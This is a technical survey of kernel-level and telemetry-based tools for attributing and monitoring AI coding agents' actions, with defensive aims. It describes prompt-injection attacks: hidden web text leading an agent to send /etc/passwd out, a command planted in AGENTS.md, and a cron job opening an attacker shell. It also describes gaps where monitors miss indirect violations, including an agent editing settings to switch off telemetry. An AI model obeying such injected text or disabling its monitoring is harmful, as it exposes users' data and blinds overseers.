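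In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system misses when it checks only tool calls. Their system enforces rules such as "run tests before committing" in the kernel. They took 38 rules from 15 software projects and had an agent produce five traces for each rule, two that obeyed it and three that broke it. Of the three violations, one was directly in a tool call, one was in a script, and one was hidden in another file behind a harmless-looking command.

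A language-model filter, a set of text patterns, and a system that tracked data between tool calls all worked at the tool-call level, and each detected between 34% and 40% of the 114 violations. ActPlane detected 77.2%. Direct violations made up 33% of the total. All the systems performed similarly on those, but the three tool-level systems detected almost none of the hidden ones.

This difference comes partly from observing the kernel and partly from the lasting state that ActPlane keeps about earlier events. The 18 rules that depend on more than one event require this state, and the tool-level systems lacked it. The traces were designed to include indirect violations, so they don't show how common these are in practice.

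ActPlane seems to have missed cases largely because its rules were too narrow. Detection rose to 94.7% after Zheng, Wu and colleagues let an agent revise the rules once, using evidence from the missed cases. But they tested the revised rules on the same cases, so this figure is probably too optimistic.

### Calls that never run

The user may reject a tool call, as happened to one of the changed calls in the company's sessions, or a hook may block it. INTACT refuses a call it cannot deliver safely and returns an explanation to the model. The captured reply looks the same in all these cases, so ExecWeave could link the call to a compatible process that the call did not start, as with a delayed approval.

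A call can also run only in part. In `npm install && pytest`, the shell starts pytest only if the installation succeeds. If it fails, the shell's arguments still include `pytest`, because they are a copy of the request. The same is true if pytest isn't installed or the command is missing a quotation mark. A match on the shell's arguments therefore shows only that the shell received the command. Showing that pytest ran requires a separate process start.

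When Qwen Code launched multi-line commands through cmd.exe on Windows, 30 of 31 started a process that ran an empty program and did none of the requested work. This happened because cmd.exe stops reading at the first line break.

### Which record answers which question

| Question | Best record | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model request? | The tool call in the provider's reply | Whether anything ran |
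| What did the shell receive? | The arguments when the shell starts | Commands that the shell reads from a file or that software types into an open shell |
| Which program ran, and on which files? | The arguments when the program starts | Built-ins, and how the program interprets its arguments |
| What did a script or build tool change? | Later process and file events | Operations that no probe covers |
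| Did the user reject the call? | The agent software's approval record | Independent confirmation |

On Linux, a kernel monitor can collect the second and third records in the same run, so it has some of the evidence that Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct with a witness. In the container example, the process arguments would include `login` but not the rest of the expression, and this difference from the tool call would point to the wrapper. To compare the arguments with the tool call reliably, the monitor would have to parse both as the shell does, because a simple string comparison would also flag every harmless wildcard.

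## Keeping the link after the agent has exited

Some effects of a tool call come later, from processes that do not descend from the agent. In Bao and colleagues' cron attack, cron starts the attacker's shell an hour after the agent writes the script and the crontab entry. A lineage filter would discard the shell's events. Even if AgentSight recorded them, it could not match them to the tool call, because its longest matching window is half a second. Only the script and the crontab file connect the shell to the agent.

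Delays like this seem to be normal in harmless work too. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions of VS Code's Copilot agent and looked for files that one session read and a different session had last written. They found 292 such links between 24 pairs of sessions. The median gap between the write and the read was 8.8 days, and only 4.5% of the gaps were ten minutes or less. A simpler rule, pairing sessions if one began within ten minutes of another's end, found only 6 of the 24 pairs.

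All 45 sessions came from one developer's workstation. Khan and K S also matched files by path and used the agent's own transcripts, so a file that the developer had replaced by hand in between would still count as linked. Some of the 292 links are probably false, but removing them seems unlikely to shorten the gap from days to something a time window would cover.

AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden try to keep the link by giving each file a provenance label, which passes to any process that later uses the file.

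### AgentLoupe's chain identifiers

When AgentLoupe detects a new, independent prompt, its eBPF program takes the next number in an increasing sequence as the *chain identifier*. AgentLoupe assigns this identifier to the thread that sent the prompt and to the thread's encrypted connection, then passes it on during certain operations.

| Operation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Fork or clone | Parent | Child |
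| Write to a file | Process | The file's inode |
| Open a file | The file's inode | Process |
| Execute a file | The file's inode | The process that runs it |
| Connect or send | Process | Socket |
| Receive | Socket | The receiving process |

An *inode* is the file system's record of a file. It holds the owner, the size and the location of the data, but not the name, so a label tied to the inode stays with the file after a rename.

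Suppose the prompt in the cron attack gets identifier 7. The agent's shell inherits 7 and passes it to the script and the crontab when it writes them. Cron gets 7 when it opens the crontab. The shell that cron starts inherits 7 from cron, and would also get it from the script. The record of that shell's network connection then carries 7, so an investigator can search for 7 and find the prompt, both files and the connection without comparing times or command lines.

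AgentLoupe labels the thread that sent the prompt, but eunomia found that Claude Code makes its network calls from a dedicated thread. If a different thread starts the shell, the identifier has to reach that thread first. Inheritance at fork or clone wouldn't help because both threads already exist. Bao and colleagues got the links they expected when they evaluated AgentLoupe with Claude Code, so it presumably shares the identifier within a process, but they do not explain how.

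AgentLoupe also needs to keep chains separate. An agent constantly opens files that it wrote for earlier prompts, and if each file passed on its old identifier, AgentLoupe would record new work under the wrong prompt. It therefore assigns a new identifier at each independent prompt. A *rollback guard* stops an older identifier from replacing a newer one, and a *cross-session guard* blocks identifiers from other sessions. Users can also set an expiry time or exclude noisy sources.

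A rejected transfer still leaves a record that links the two chains. AgentLoupe similarly links two chains when a session opens a labelled instruction file before the user types anything. The session first takes the file's identifier, say 7. When the user's prompt arrives, AgentLoupe assigns the session a new identifier, say 12, and writes one record whose `related_chain_id` field contains 7. It records later events under 12, but the investigator can still follow the reference back to 7.

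This is a sensible way to record a weak connection. The reference shows that the session opened a file written in chain 7, but not that the model acted on what it read. Such references could also become very common. A developer like the one in Khan and K S's study would accumulate hundreds, nearly all from ordinary work.

The published rules appear to give each process only one identifier at a time, so a file built from the output of two chains can end up linked to only one of them. For example, a packaging script might read a file from chain 5, then one from chain 7 of the same session, and put both in an archive. Identifier 7 replaces 5, so the archive carries only 7. The log would still record the script opening the first file, but a search for chain 5 would not lead directly to the archive.

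### One prompt or a whole session

Bao and colleagues say the label identifies the model interaction behind an action. It seems to identify something broader, because they report five model interactions in a single "session chain" for the cron attack.

A user's message may start a chain that continues through the requests that return tool results, since those are not independent prompts. A chain would then cover everything the agent did in response to one message. But the phrase "session chain" suggests that it may cover the whole session, and the paper does not specify which.

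Labeling each prompt rather than each session matters a great deal in long sessions. In Khan and K S's data, the agent made 20,577 tool calls in response to 2,336 prompts. A label for each prompt would leave an investigator with an average of about 9 tool calls to consider, compared with about 457 if only the session were labeled.

On either reading, the identifier does not identify a specific tool call, so the investigator still has to compare commands and times to find the call that wrote the crontab, although only within one chain. If a model response contains the same pytest call twice, both test processes and all their files would have the same identifier.

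### Agent-Warden's four rules

Agent-Warden's label is a simpler yes-or-no mark that shows whether a process or file has a recorded connection to a monitored agent. The agent's own process starts with the mark, which then spreads by four rules.

1. **Process to child.** A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it loads another program.
2. **Process to file.** When a marked process successfully writes data to a regular file, the file gets the mark. Renaming the file doesn't remove it.
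3. **File to reader.** When an unmarked process successfully reads data from a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. **Exiting child to parent.** When a marked process exits, its parent gets the mark.

The exit rule covers a child that gets the mark by reading a file. For example, a shell script might run `cat` to read a marked file and receive the text through a pipe. Agent-Warden does not record pipes, so without the exit rule the script would stay unmarked even though it has the file's contents.

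Cui and colleagues write the whole process as one update:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ(t) is a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each process and file, where 1 means marked. The matrix C(t) describes the event at step *t* with a single 1, in the row of the possible source of a mark and the column of its possible recipient. For a write, the source is the process and the recipient is the file, and for a read it is the other way round. The symbol ⊗ stands for matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition, and ∨ means "or" applied to each entry. So every existing mark stays, and the recipient gets a mark if the source has one. A rename does not appear in C(t) because it moves no marks.

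Take an agent A, a process S that runs a script for it, a file F and an independent reader R, in that order.

| Event | Position of the 1 in C(t) | τ(t) ⊗ C(t) | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring starts | None | None | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| A starts S | Row A, column S | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| S writes F | Row S, column F | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| S exits | Row S, column A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
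| R reads F | Row F, column R | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

R gets the mark even if A exited long before, because the last step depends only on F. But if R had read F before S wrote to it, F's entry would still have been 0, and R would have stayed unmarked even after S's write marked F.

R's final 1 does not show which tool call was responsible, or even which agent if Agent-Warden was monitoring two. To find the agent, an investigator needs the graph that Agent-Warden builds in user space from its record of each step. The investigator can use it to trace R back to F, then to S and A. The graph can't show which of A's tool calls started S, because Agent-Warden does not capture model traffic. If a second agent had also written to F, the graph would contain two routes back from R, and the investigator could not use the mark to choose between them.

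The marks and the graph can also become inconsistent. Agent-Warden updates marks inside the kernel but sends the steps to user space through a ring buffer, which can lose records under load. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) warns that missing events can sever connections in a provenance graph. R might then have a mark but no recorded route that explains it.

### How false links spread

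Suppose that R is a search indexer, a service that runs for weeks and reads most of the files on the machine. After reading F, it writes an index file G for a different project, and a program Q reads G. With the entries in the order A, S, F, R, G, Q, the marks change as follows:

- After R reads F: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0)
- After R writes G: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0)
- After Q reads G: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

G need not contain any data from F. The "or" in the update never turns a 1 back into a 0, so R stays marked for as long as it runs, and everything it writes in that time is marked too. If the indexer writes 1,000 files a day, it could mark up to 7,000 in a week, of which perhaps one is related to the agent.

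Security researchers call this *dependency explosion*. *HADES* (2024) describes it in long-running processes, where a tracker treats each input as a possible cause of every later output. Shared files have a similar effect. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar) gives the example of `.bash_history`, the file where the Bash shell saves past commands. Every shell that reads it then depends on every shell that wrote to it before.

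Agent-Warden's exit rule can also create false links. The published rules make no exception for the agent's own process, so if a developer starts the agent from a terminal, the agent's exit would mark the terminal's shell. Every command the developer typed there afterwards would inherit the mark. Cui and colleagues accept that the rule creates false links when a parent never uses its child's output. They also note that if the original parent has already exited, the mark may go to a process that adopts orphaned processes, such as systemd. They call this a "boundary case", but it could be more serious than that, because systemd starts most services on many Linux machines, and every service it started afterwards would inherit the mark.

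AgentLoupe has no exit rule, but it can label unrelated cron jobs with the agent's identifier. Cron takes identifier 7 when it opens the crontab. The guards don't remove it, because cron never sends a prompt and so never gets a new number. Under the published rules, the nightly backup that cron starts would also get 7. Excluding cron would prevent this, and the attacker's shell would still get 7 when it opened the script. But if the crontab entry contained the whole command and no script, excluding cron would also remove the link to the attacker's shell.

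*After the Breach* (2024) describes the traditional remedy as splitting a long-running process into units and treating each output as dependent only on inputs from the same unit. AgentLoupe's fresh identifiers split the agent's activity this way, with a new unit starting at each prompt. Cron and the indexer would need a different boundary, such as the start of each job.

Hossain and colleagues let the labels weaken instead. In their system, MORSE, each process and file has an integrity score, and data with a score below 0.5 counts as suspicious. A harmless process that reads suspicious data takes on its low score, but then recovers towards 0.75, closing half the remaining distance every quarter of a second. Starting from a score *v*, after *t* seconds it has reached

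0.75 − (0.75 − *v*) × 2^(−*t*/0.25).

A process whose score falls to 0.15 is therefore back at 0.45 after a quarter of a second and above 0.5 after about a third of a second. MORSE also adds 0.2 to the score each time a harmless process passes it to a file, so suspicion fades after a couple of files. Neither the recovery over time nor the added 0.2 applies to processes that run suspicious code.

They tested this on attacks that an independent team had carried out in exercises for the US defence research agency DARPA. Compared with unrestricted spreading, it made the graphs about 35 times smaller on average without losing any relevant part of an attack. The largest graph shrank from 59,967 nodes to 1,988. With an allowance of more than 0.25 at each write, however, MORSE missed suspicious data that had passed through a pipe on its way to a file, because the data then looked clean.

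A similar method might work well for cron. Scores recover in processes but not in files, so cron's score would recover long before the nightly backup, while the agent's script would keep its low score until a shell ran it. But the recovery time would need to change. Hossain and colleagues chose a quarter of a second because an attack on a program usually succeeds or fails quickly. If a program took ten minutes to turn an agent's file into a report, its score would recover before it wrote anything, even if the report depended entirely on the file.

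Labels can also expire. *Marlin* (2024) removes them after a set time or number of steps, and AgentLoupe can optionally remove them after a set time. For the developer in Khan and K S's study, an expiry of 8.8 days would have removed about half of the links between sessions, so an expiry short enough to limit how far labels spread through a busy service would probably remove many real links too.

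Labels can also fail to spread far enough. In the running example, the login test used port 5432, the standard port for the PostgreSQL database. PostgreSQL gives each connection its own server process, and AgentLoupe could pass the chain identifier to that process along with the query. But other PostgreSQL processes later write much of the changed data from shared memory to disk. AgentLoupe lists no probe for shared memory, and Agent-Warden doesn't cover it either. If the test deleted a user account, the chain might therefore end before the change reached the data file.

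### What the tests covered

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. For the cron attack, AgentLoupe recorded one chain of 165 log entries, which led from the user's request through the script and cron to the shell's network connection. In the test, that connection went to an address on the same machine.

In the other test, an agent session added an instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance about a project. A later, independent session opened the file and ran the planted command when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries in two chains over five model interactions, and linked the chains through the file. An observer model also rated both attacks as serious, but the links did not depend on its judgement.

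These tests show that the identifiers can work where lineage and timing fail, but not how often the identifiers are right. Bao and colleagues call the association "definitive" because every record already carries its identifier, so none has to be inferred later. At the end of the paper, they write that the rates of false and missed links "remain unquantified" and that dependency explosion is still a risk.

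Both statements can be true only if "definitive" means that a record identifies one particular chain. That chain could still be the wrong one, as it would be for a backup job that inherited identifier 7 from cron. The method avoids the guesswork of matching times and text, but it relies instead on the assumption that whatever passes between processes and files carries the agent's influence.

Bao and colleagues also do not report running AgentSight on either attack. They argue that its design would make it fail, which is convincing for cron, and list a direct comparison as future work.

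Agent-Warden's test used a single predefined scenario, the one with the renamed temporary file that Langfuse could not follow. The separate script read the file through `cat`, and the exit rule marked that script when `cat` exited. Cui and colleagues ran the scenario 30 times for each combination of two storage backends and two machines. They inspected all 120 graphs by hand and found the expected chain in every one.

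Thirty successes in 30 runs of a single set-up are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, though the true rate for this scenario is probably much lower because the rules are fixed. The more serious limit is that Cui and colleagues derived the expected graph from Agent-Warden's own rules. They report no check that unrelated processes stayed unmarked, so a monitor that marked far too much could have passed the same test.

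A better test needs cases in which the researchers know that no data passed. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for NeuroTaint, a system that analyses an agent's application logs. NeuroTaint stores labels with the agent's saved memory, so it can connect a document saved in one session to a report written days later. In half of the test's 400 scenarios, material from an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 connections and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935.

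The comparison system, FIDES, treated a path from the source to the action as strong evidence of a connection. It raised a false alarm in 106 (53%) of the 200 scenarios that had no connection. Kernel labels rely on similar evidence, because they record that a path exists but not what travelled along it. The 53% rate does not apply to AgentLoupe or Agent-Warden, because Cai and colleagues included cases designed to cause false alarms and built both the benchmark and the winning system. Still, a similar set of files and processes with known answers would be enough to measure what both kernel papers leave open.

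### When a label disappears

A label kept in memory can't last as long as a file, which can stay on disk for years. Warden-Local, one of Agent-Warden's backends, uses a type of eBPF map that attaches data to an inode. According to eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_INODE_STORAGE*, an entry disappears automatically when the kernel deletes its inode.

The inode here is the kernel's copy in memory, so the label can be lost while the file still exists. Linux keeps copies of recently used inodes and drops some of them when memory runs short. When a program next opens the file, the kernel makes a new copy from the disk, without the label. A restart clears all the copies in memory, along with their labels.

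Cui and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In their test, the delayed read came tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended. Over a gap of 8.8 days, a laptop may well restart, and a few large builds could push many older inodes out of memory.

AgentLoupe stores its labels in eBPF maps indexed by resource identity. These entries can remain after the kernel drops an inode from memory, which would be an advantage over Warden-Local. But the maps are also in kernel memory, so a restart would erase them unless another program saved and restored them. Bao and colleagues don't describe such a program, although they say their labels do not decay with time.

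A map can also keep a label for too long. File systems reuse inode numbers after files are deleted, much as Linux reuses process numbers. If AgentLoupe identified a file by its inode number alone and left the old entry in place, a new file could inherit the deleted file's label. Bao and colleagues do not say exactly how AgentLoupe identifies files or when it removes entries.

To make labels permanent, Cui and colleagues suggest storing them in *extended attributes*, small named values that many file systems can keep on disk with a file. The labels would then survive a restart and a rename. An agent usually runs with its user's rights, so it could normally change the ordinary attributes of any file that user can write to. To prevent this, the monitor could use another type of attribute in Linux that only privileged programs can change. Neither type would reliably reach another machine, since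 Git, for example, does not store extended attributes.

Their other suggestion is to keep the labels in a separate database, which needs a way to recognise a file when it reappears. A path is simple to store, but it stops matching when someone renames the file, and it wrongly matches a new file that takes the old one's place. Khan and K S's prototype uses paths, scrambled for privacy. They plan to add *content digests*, short values calculated from a file's bytes. A digest would recognise an exact copy even on another machine, but it changes if someone edits a single character.

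The size of such a database need not be a problem. Khan and K S stored more than five months of one developer's agent activity in 15.2 MB, but they recorded the actions the agent reported, not the much larger stream of kernel events. Permanent storage would add work each time a monitor labelled a file. Cui and colleagues leave both options for future research.

The recorded events can outlast the labels because AgentLoupe writes its audit records to a database on disk. After a restart, an investigator could still find that chain 7 wrote a certain script, but would have to connect any later use of the script to the chain by hand, and could do so only if the monitor had recorded that use. The time of the last restart is therefore worth checking before treating an unlabelled file as unconnected to the agent.

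## Several agents in one process, and tools on other machines

The four prototypes mainly use processes to distinguish one agent's activity from another's. But a *sub-agent*, which an agent starts to handle part of its task, may be another conversation with the model inside the same program. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes frameworks such as AutoGen as managing agents this way, as objects in one application process with their own scheduling and message queues. The kernel has no record of those objects, so if process 4100 hosts a tester and a reviewer, a connection from 4100 looks the same whichever agent caused it.

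### Where each agent runs

In Claude Code, whether agents share a process depends on the settings. Each sub-agent has its own system prompt and its own context window (the text the model receives), but Anthropic states that sub-agents work within a single session. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, in which each teammate is a full session. These sessions still run inside the main terminal by default, in a mode called "in-process". Another mode uses a terminal program such as tmux to give each teammate its own pane.

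| Arrangement | Operating-system processes | What could identify the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen group chat | One for the framework | The framework's own records |
| Claude Code sub-agents | Apparently one per session | System prompts in the model traffic, or Claude Code's telemetry |
| Claude Code team, in-process | Apparently one per team | The same |
| Claude Code team, separate panes | At least one per teammate | The process, together with the team's configuration file |
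| Quine | One per agent | The process number and its arguments |

tmux's server process starts the program in each pane, so teammates in separate panes don't descend from the lead agent. A lineage filter that started at the lead would discard their events. Claude Code keeps the teammates' names and pane identifiers in a configuration file, which would let an investigator match each pane to a teammate. It deletes that file's folder when the session ends, so the monitor would need to copy the file before then.

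Teammates send messages by writing to each other's mailboxes, which are files with the recipient's name in the path. When teammates run in separate panes, a kernel monitor could record one teammate's process writing to a mailbox and another's reading from it, and Agent-Warden's provenance label would pass between them. In the in-process mode, the same process presumably does both, so the path is the only sign of who received the message.

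Ke's system, Quine, gives every agent its own process and passes its instructions as a command-line argument. An ordinary program-start event would therefore record both the new agent and its task, such as "Assess risk level for each change". The process number still doesn't perfectly identify an agent. A Quine agent that runs short of context can call `exec` to replace itself with a fresh copy, which keeps the number but starts a new conversation. It can also replace itself with a different program that keeps the same number. Existing frameworks would need a substantial redesign to work this way, and Ke doesn't claim that Quine performs tasks better than they do.

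### Processes that serve many tool calls

A process can also outlast the tool call that started it. Some agents, such as Terminus-2, type their commands into a shell that stays open. If process 4120 were such a shell, it might run thirty commands after a single program start. Programs launched by the shell would still appear as new child processes, but built-in commands would not. A `cd` in one call would also change which files a later call opened. If the agent software had put an identifier in the shell's environment for the first call, every later command would inherit the same one unless the software replaced it.

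MCP servers, which offer tools to agents, raise a similar difficulty when they run on the same machine. Claude Code starts some of them as child processes, which stay running and receive tool calls as messages. A call may not start a new process, in which case ExecWeave's matcher would have no process to match to it. If two sub-agents share a server, process lineage correctly connects the server's file writes to process 4100 but doesn't show which sub-agent requested them.

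In AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues label the thread that sends a prompt, not the whole process. This separates agents only if each has its own thread, and Claude Code makes all its TLS calls from one. Suppose sub-agent A sends a prompt that gets identifier 7, and sub-agent B then sends one that gets 8. The shared thread now carries 8, so a shell that Claude Code starts for A could inherit B's identifier. If AgentLoupe doesn't treat a sub-agent's request as a new, independent prompt, A and B keep the same identifier and the label doesn't separate them. Bao and colleagues report no test with sub-agents running in parallel.

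### Three AutoGen agents and one process

ExecWeave's only real run is a small example of the shared-process problem. Wong and Chen ran a group chat in AutoGen 0.7.5 with a small Qwen model, which Ollama served on the same machine. An adapter inside the framework recorded the agents and their messages. Separately, the portable collector took snapshots of processes and connections every 20 milliseconds.

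For the run to pass, the chat had to finish without a model failure, and the collector had to detect the framework's process and its connection to Ollama. The process references in the adapter's record also had to match a process the collector had observed. The run met these conditions over four requests and four responses. Its graph had 60 nodes and 61 edges, and all three agent references in it resolved to the framework's process.

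This confirms that ExecWeave can join the two records, since a process named in the agent record also appeared independently in the operating-system record. It can't show which agent caused a given effect of that process. If the framework's process had deleted a file, the graph would have connected all three agents to the process, with no evidence of which one caused the deletion.

The adapter's record may show which agent made each model request, but the connection to Ollama belongs to the process the agents share. ExecWeave also merges repeated observations of the same relation into one edge with a count, so several connections to Ollama could appear as one line. When its viewer hides intermediate steps and the responsible agent is unclear, it keeps the surrounding context and doesn't pick an agent. That is the right choice, because readers would take a line from an agent to a deleted file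 to mean that the agent deleted it.

Wong and Chen present the run as a check of one framework version with one local model, and it can't support much broader conclusions.

### AgentSight's six sub-agents

A harder case in AgentSight involves six Claude Code sub-agents working in a shared session, with 3,153 events after correlation. The frontend agent and the test agent sometimes had to wait for each other, and competition for locked files caused many retries. Zheng and colleagues concluded that dividing roles more clearly could reduce running time and token costs, though they don't report trying it.

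To name these two agents, a person or the observer model must have assigned at least some activity to individual sub-agents. The paper describes the case in one paragraph and doesn't explain how this was done. One plausible method is to use the model traffic, because each sub-agent has its own system prompt and AgentSight captures the requests that contain it. A monitor could sort the requests by sub-agent and then match each response to kernel events by timing and shared text.

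That second step is weakest where agents compete for a file, because both agents' tool calls are likely to name it. Timing helps less as more agents work at once. Suppose that each of the six gets a response every 10 seconds on average, at independent times. For any event, the chance that at least one of the other five got a response in the preceding 500 milliseconds is

1 − e^(−5 × 0.5/10) ≈ 22%.

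Many of those overlaps would be harmless because the commands differ. But Claude Code can also change files with its Edit and Write tools, which don't need a shell. The shared process presumably makes those changes itself, so there is no child process to match.

The finding about locked files may not have needed accurate attribution. An error message about a lock normally goes back to the model as a tool result, so the model traffic alone could reveal the problem and the retries. The kernel probes that Zheng and colleagues name don't include the calls that lock a file.

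The case therefore shows that AgentSight can record a session with several agents and help find a coordination problem. It doesn't show that AgentSight assigned individual file changes or connections to the right sub-agent, because there was no independent record to check the assignments against.

### What the local machine records of remote work

Suppose the agent runs `pytest tests/test_auth.py` in a sandbox hosted by another company. The local kernel trace shows process 4100 sending and receiving encrypted data. A uprobe on the TLS library might recover the command and the reply, "1 failed, 4 passed". The processes started by the command, the test file and the database connection are all on the other machine, so the local trace doesn't include them.

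The same limit applies to remote MCP servers and to hosted models, which run on the provider's systems. According to Wong and Chen, local evidence can establish the client's call and the network boundary but not what the remote tool did internally. It may not show a separate connection for each call, because HTTP lets a program send many requests over one open connection. An agent reading a file and then contacting a server doesn't prove that the file's contents left the machine.

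A missing reply is also ambiguous. If a request to delete a user account times out, the local trace would be the same whether the remote server deleted the account but failed to report it or never received the request.

Sometimes the agent itself is remote, as in Claude Code's cloud sessions. A monitor on the user's computer would miss all the processes these sessions start. An organisation that controls its own sandbox can put a monitor inside it, but then has to combine records from two machines, where process ID 4120 may refer to different processes and the clocks may disagree.

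### Sending an identifier with the request

A shared identifier can link records that can't be matched by process or timestamp. *Trace context*, a standard format for such identifiers, contains one for the whole trace and another for the current step. Claude Code's tracing feature uses this format both on the local machine and beyond it.

An investigator can use the structure of the trace to distinguish sub-agents that share a process. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent's model requests and tool calls appear beneath the parent's call that started it. Each shell command already inherits the identifier of its own execution, so an investigator could trace a pytest process to the tool call, then to the sub-agent and its parent. Zheng and colleagues' experiment would be much more informative if someone repeated it and checked the results against this trace. The method wouldn't identify the source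 of edits made inside the shared process, because they start no new process that could inherit an identifier. The investigator would need the telemetry for the edit itself, which omits the tool's input by default.

Claude Code puts the same kind of identifier in a `traceparent` header on requests to Anthropic's API and to MCP servers reached over HTTP. The API's reply contains another header, which Claude Code records as a link to the server's trace. According to GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support*, the Copilot SDK passes trace context from an application to the command-line agent, and from the agent to the code that handles a tool call. An MCP server could therefore support both vendors' agents with one format.

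The connection breaks, though, if any party on the route fails to pass the identifier on. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't send the header to third-party model providers, and some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. Wong and Chen give the example of W&B Weave, a tracing product that can record the client and server sides of an MCP call but can join them only if the context passes between the two.

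### Relying on the remote side's records

The identifier is of little use unless the remote operator keeps records and shares them. For a hosted model or a commercial MCP server, that depends on the contract. The operator may also hesitate to release detailed process and file events if they expose other customers' work. A summary avoids that problem but gives the investigator less to check.

Even complete telemetry from a server shows only what the server reported. Wong and Chen would store a remote span as a report, separate from what their collectors observe on the machine. If an MCP server logs a database query as read-only, an investigator still has to trust the server or get a separate record from the database.

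An organisation can have Claude Code's cloud sessions export telemetry if their network rules allow connections to its collector. Anyone who uses the cloud environment can read its variables, so Anthropic advises against storing the collector's password in them. By default, Claude Code keeps working and reports no error if the export fails. It sends traces every 5 seconds, and killing the process loses any it hasn't yet sent. A project's settings file can switch off a type of telemetry unless the administrator or user has fixed that setting elsewhere, so an agent that can edit the file might be able to turn off that telemetry for later sessions.

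Telemetry can also attribute events to the wrong principal. If a company builds a multi-customer service on Claude Code, each event records the identity of the company's credential, so the developers have to add the customer's identity to each request.

### A runtime that records its own actions

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) instead makes the runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, responsible for recording them. Each agent has its own identity and permissions within the runtime, and a recorded parent. A pool of threads runs the agents, so several can share one operating-system process and still have separate identities in the runtime's log.

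When an agent asks to change a file or call a remote service, the runtime goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the exact target and checks the agent's permissions.
2. It saves the intended operation in a database before any outside code runs.
3. It checks the permissions again and sends the request.
4. It classifies the result as committed, failed or unknown, and links it to the model call, the tool call and any human approval.
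5. It charges the resources used to the agent's budget.

The "unknown" result covers the timed-out deletion. If the runtime crashes after sending the request, on restart it doesn't resend the request or treat it as having had no effect. It may check for a receipt if the remote service provides one. The database would show that the agent requested the deletion and that the outcome is unresolved, which is more than a local kernel trace could establish.

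Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, and all 119 effects the tasks performed had a matching audit record. The runtime also handled all six points in a crash test correctly. These are good results for the recording mechanism, but they cover only actions that passed through it.

Adopting Agent libOS would take a lot of work for anyone with an existing agent, since the agent would have to perform its actions through the new runtime. The runtime can call MCP servers but can't act as one, and it has no built-in OpenTelemetry integration to join its records to other traces. Zhang makes no claim about its overhead.

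It also requires an investigator to trust the runtime, the Python interpreter, the database and the operating system. An administrator with direct access to the database can alter the evidence. For remote calls, a complete record doesn't prove that the service behaved honestly.

Agent libOS also isn't designed to record everything on the host. If an agent has permission to run `sh check.sh`, the runtime can record that operation, but a `git commit` inside the script could run with the user's rights and not be logged separately. A kernel monitor could supply the missing events, and they would be easy to match to the recorded operation if the runtime logged the process ID of the shell it started.

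## Judging purpose from a linked trace

A linked trace may show that an agent's command deleted a user account, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted that. AgentSight and AgentLoupe use an observer model to judge this.

### From a trace to a verdict

Once AgentSight has linked the events, it writes them to a structured log and puts the log in a prompt that instructs the observer to act as a security analyst. AgentSight's final output is the observer's written explanation and confidence score. To limit delays, AgentSight runs this analysis separately from its real-time monitoring, so the verdict may arrive after any damage is done.

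AgentLoupe builds its prompt from one chain of events and any chains linked to it. Its observer returns a list of findings, each with a threat level, a confidence and the events that support it. A reader can check those events against the trace.

Even if every link in the trace is correct, a verdict about purpose depends on three further questions:

- **Cause:** did the user's request lead the model to make the call, or did text from a file or web page?
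- **Authorization:** was the effect something the user wanted and was entitled to ask for?
- **Stated reason:** does the explanation in the model's output match what produced that output?

An agent can follow an instruction on a web page and do what the user wanted, such as installing a missing package. It can also misread the user's request and delete the wrong account, with no outside text involved.

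### Four cases with high scores or clear faults

In AgentSight's prompt-injection case, an agent was building a C project whose README pointed it to a web page. Hidden text on the page led the agent to send `/etc/passwd` to an outside server, using a command that looked like a step in the build. The observer processed the 37 merged events and gave the trace a high attack score, though Zheng and colleagues do not report the number. Its explanation was that the actions did not fit the goal of building the project.

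The file and network events alone would have been weak evidence. `/etc/passwd` lists the machine's user accounts, and many ordinary programs open it to look up a name. For example, when git downloads code over SSH, the SSH program normally opens this file and then connects to a server, so an innocent step in the same build could produce the same two events. The observer also had the request, the web page and the command, and this context is the best argument for using an observer.

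In the reasoning-loop case, a research agent built with the crewAI framework and GPT-4o mini called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use and passed the trace to the observer, which identified the tool error as the cause.

A program that counted identical failed calls could probably have found this loop from the model traffic alone. Zheng, Yang and colleagues found that coding agents often run the same test many times in a row, so counting repeated commands without reading the results would work less well. An observer that reads the errors might distinguish a stuck agent from one that is making progress, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

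Bao and colleagues report a threat level of 5 for both of their attacks, with a confidence of 0.95 for the delayed cron job and 0.90 for the instruction planted in `AGENTS.md`. They do not explain the scale.

The paper argues that whether a change to the crontab is benign or malicious depends on the request behind it. But in its cron attack, the attacker asked the agent to install the job, so the action matched the request. The observer's findings were about the kind of action: a lasting cron entry and a shell connected to an attacker. The case with the planted instruction is a better test of judging purpose, because the user made an ordinary request and the agent ran an unrelated command. The findings in that case included "intent deviation".

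### Scores without controls

In all four cases, the researchers had set up an attack or were looking at a clear fault. Neither paper reports what the observer returned for harmless sessions. An observer that rated every trace as dangerous would have done equally well on the three attacks.

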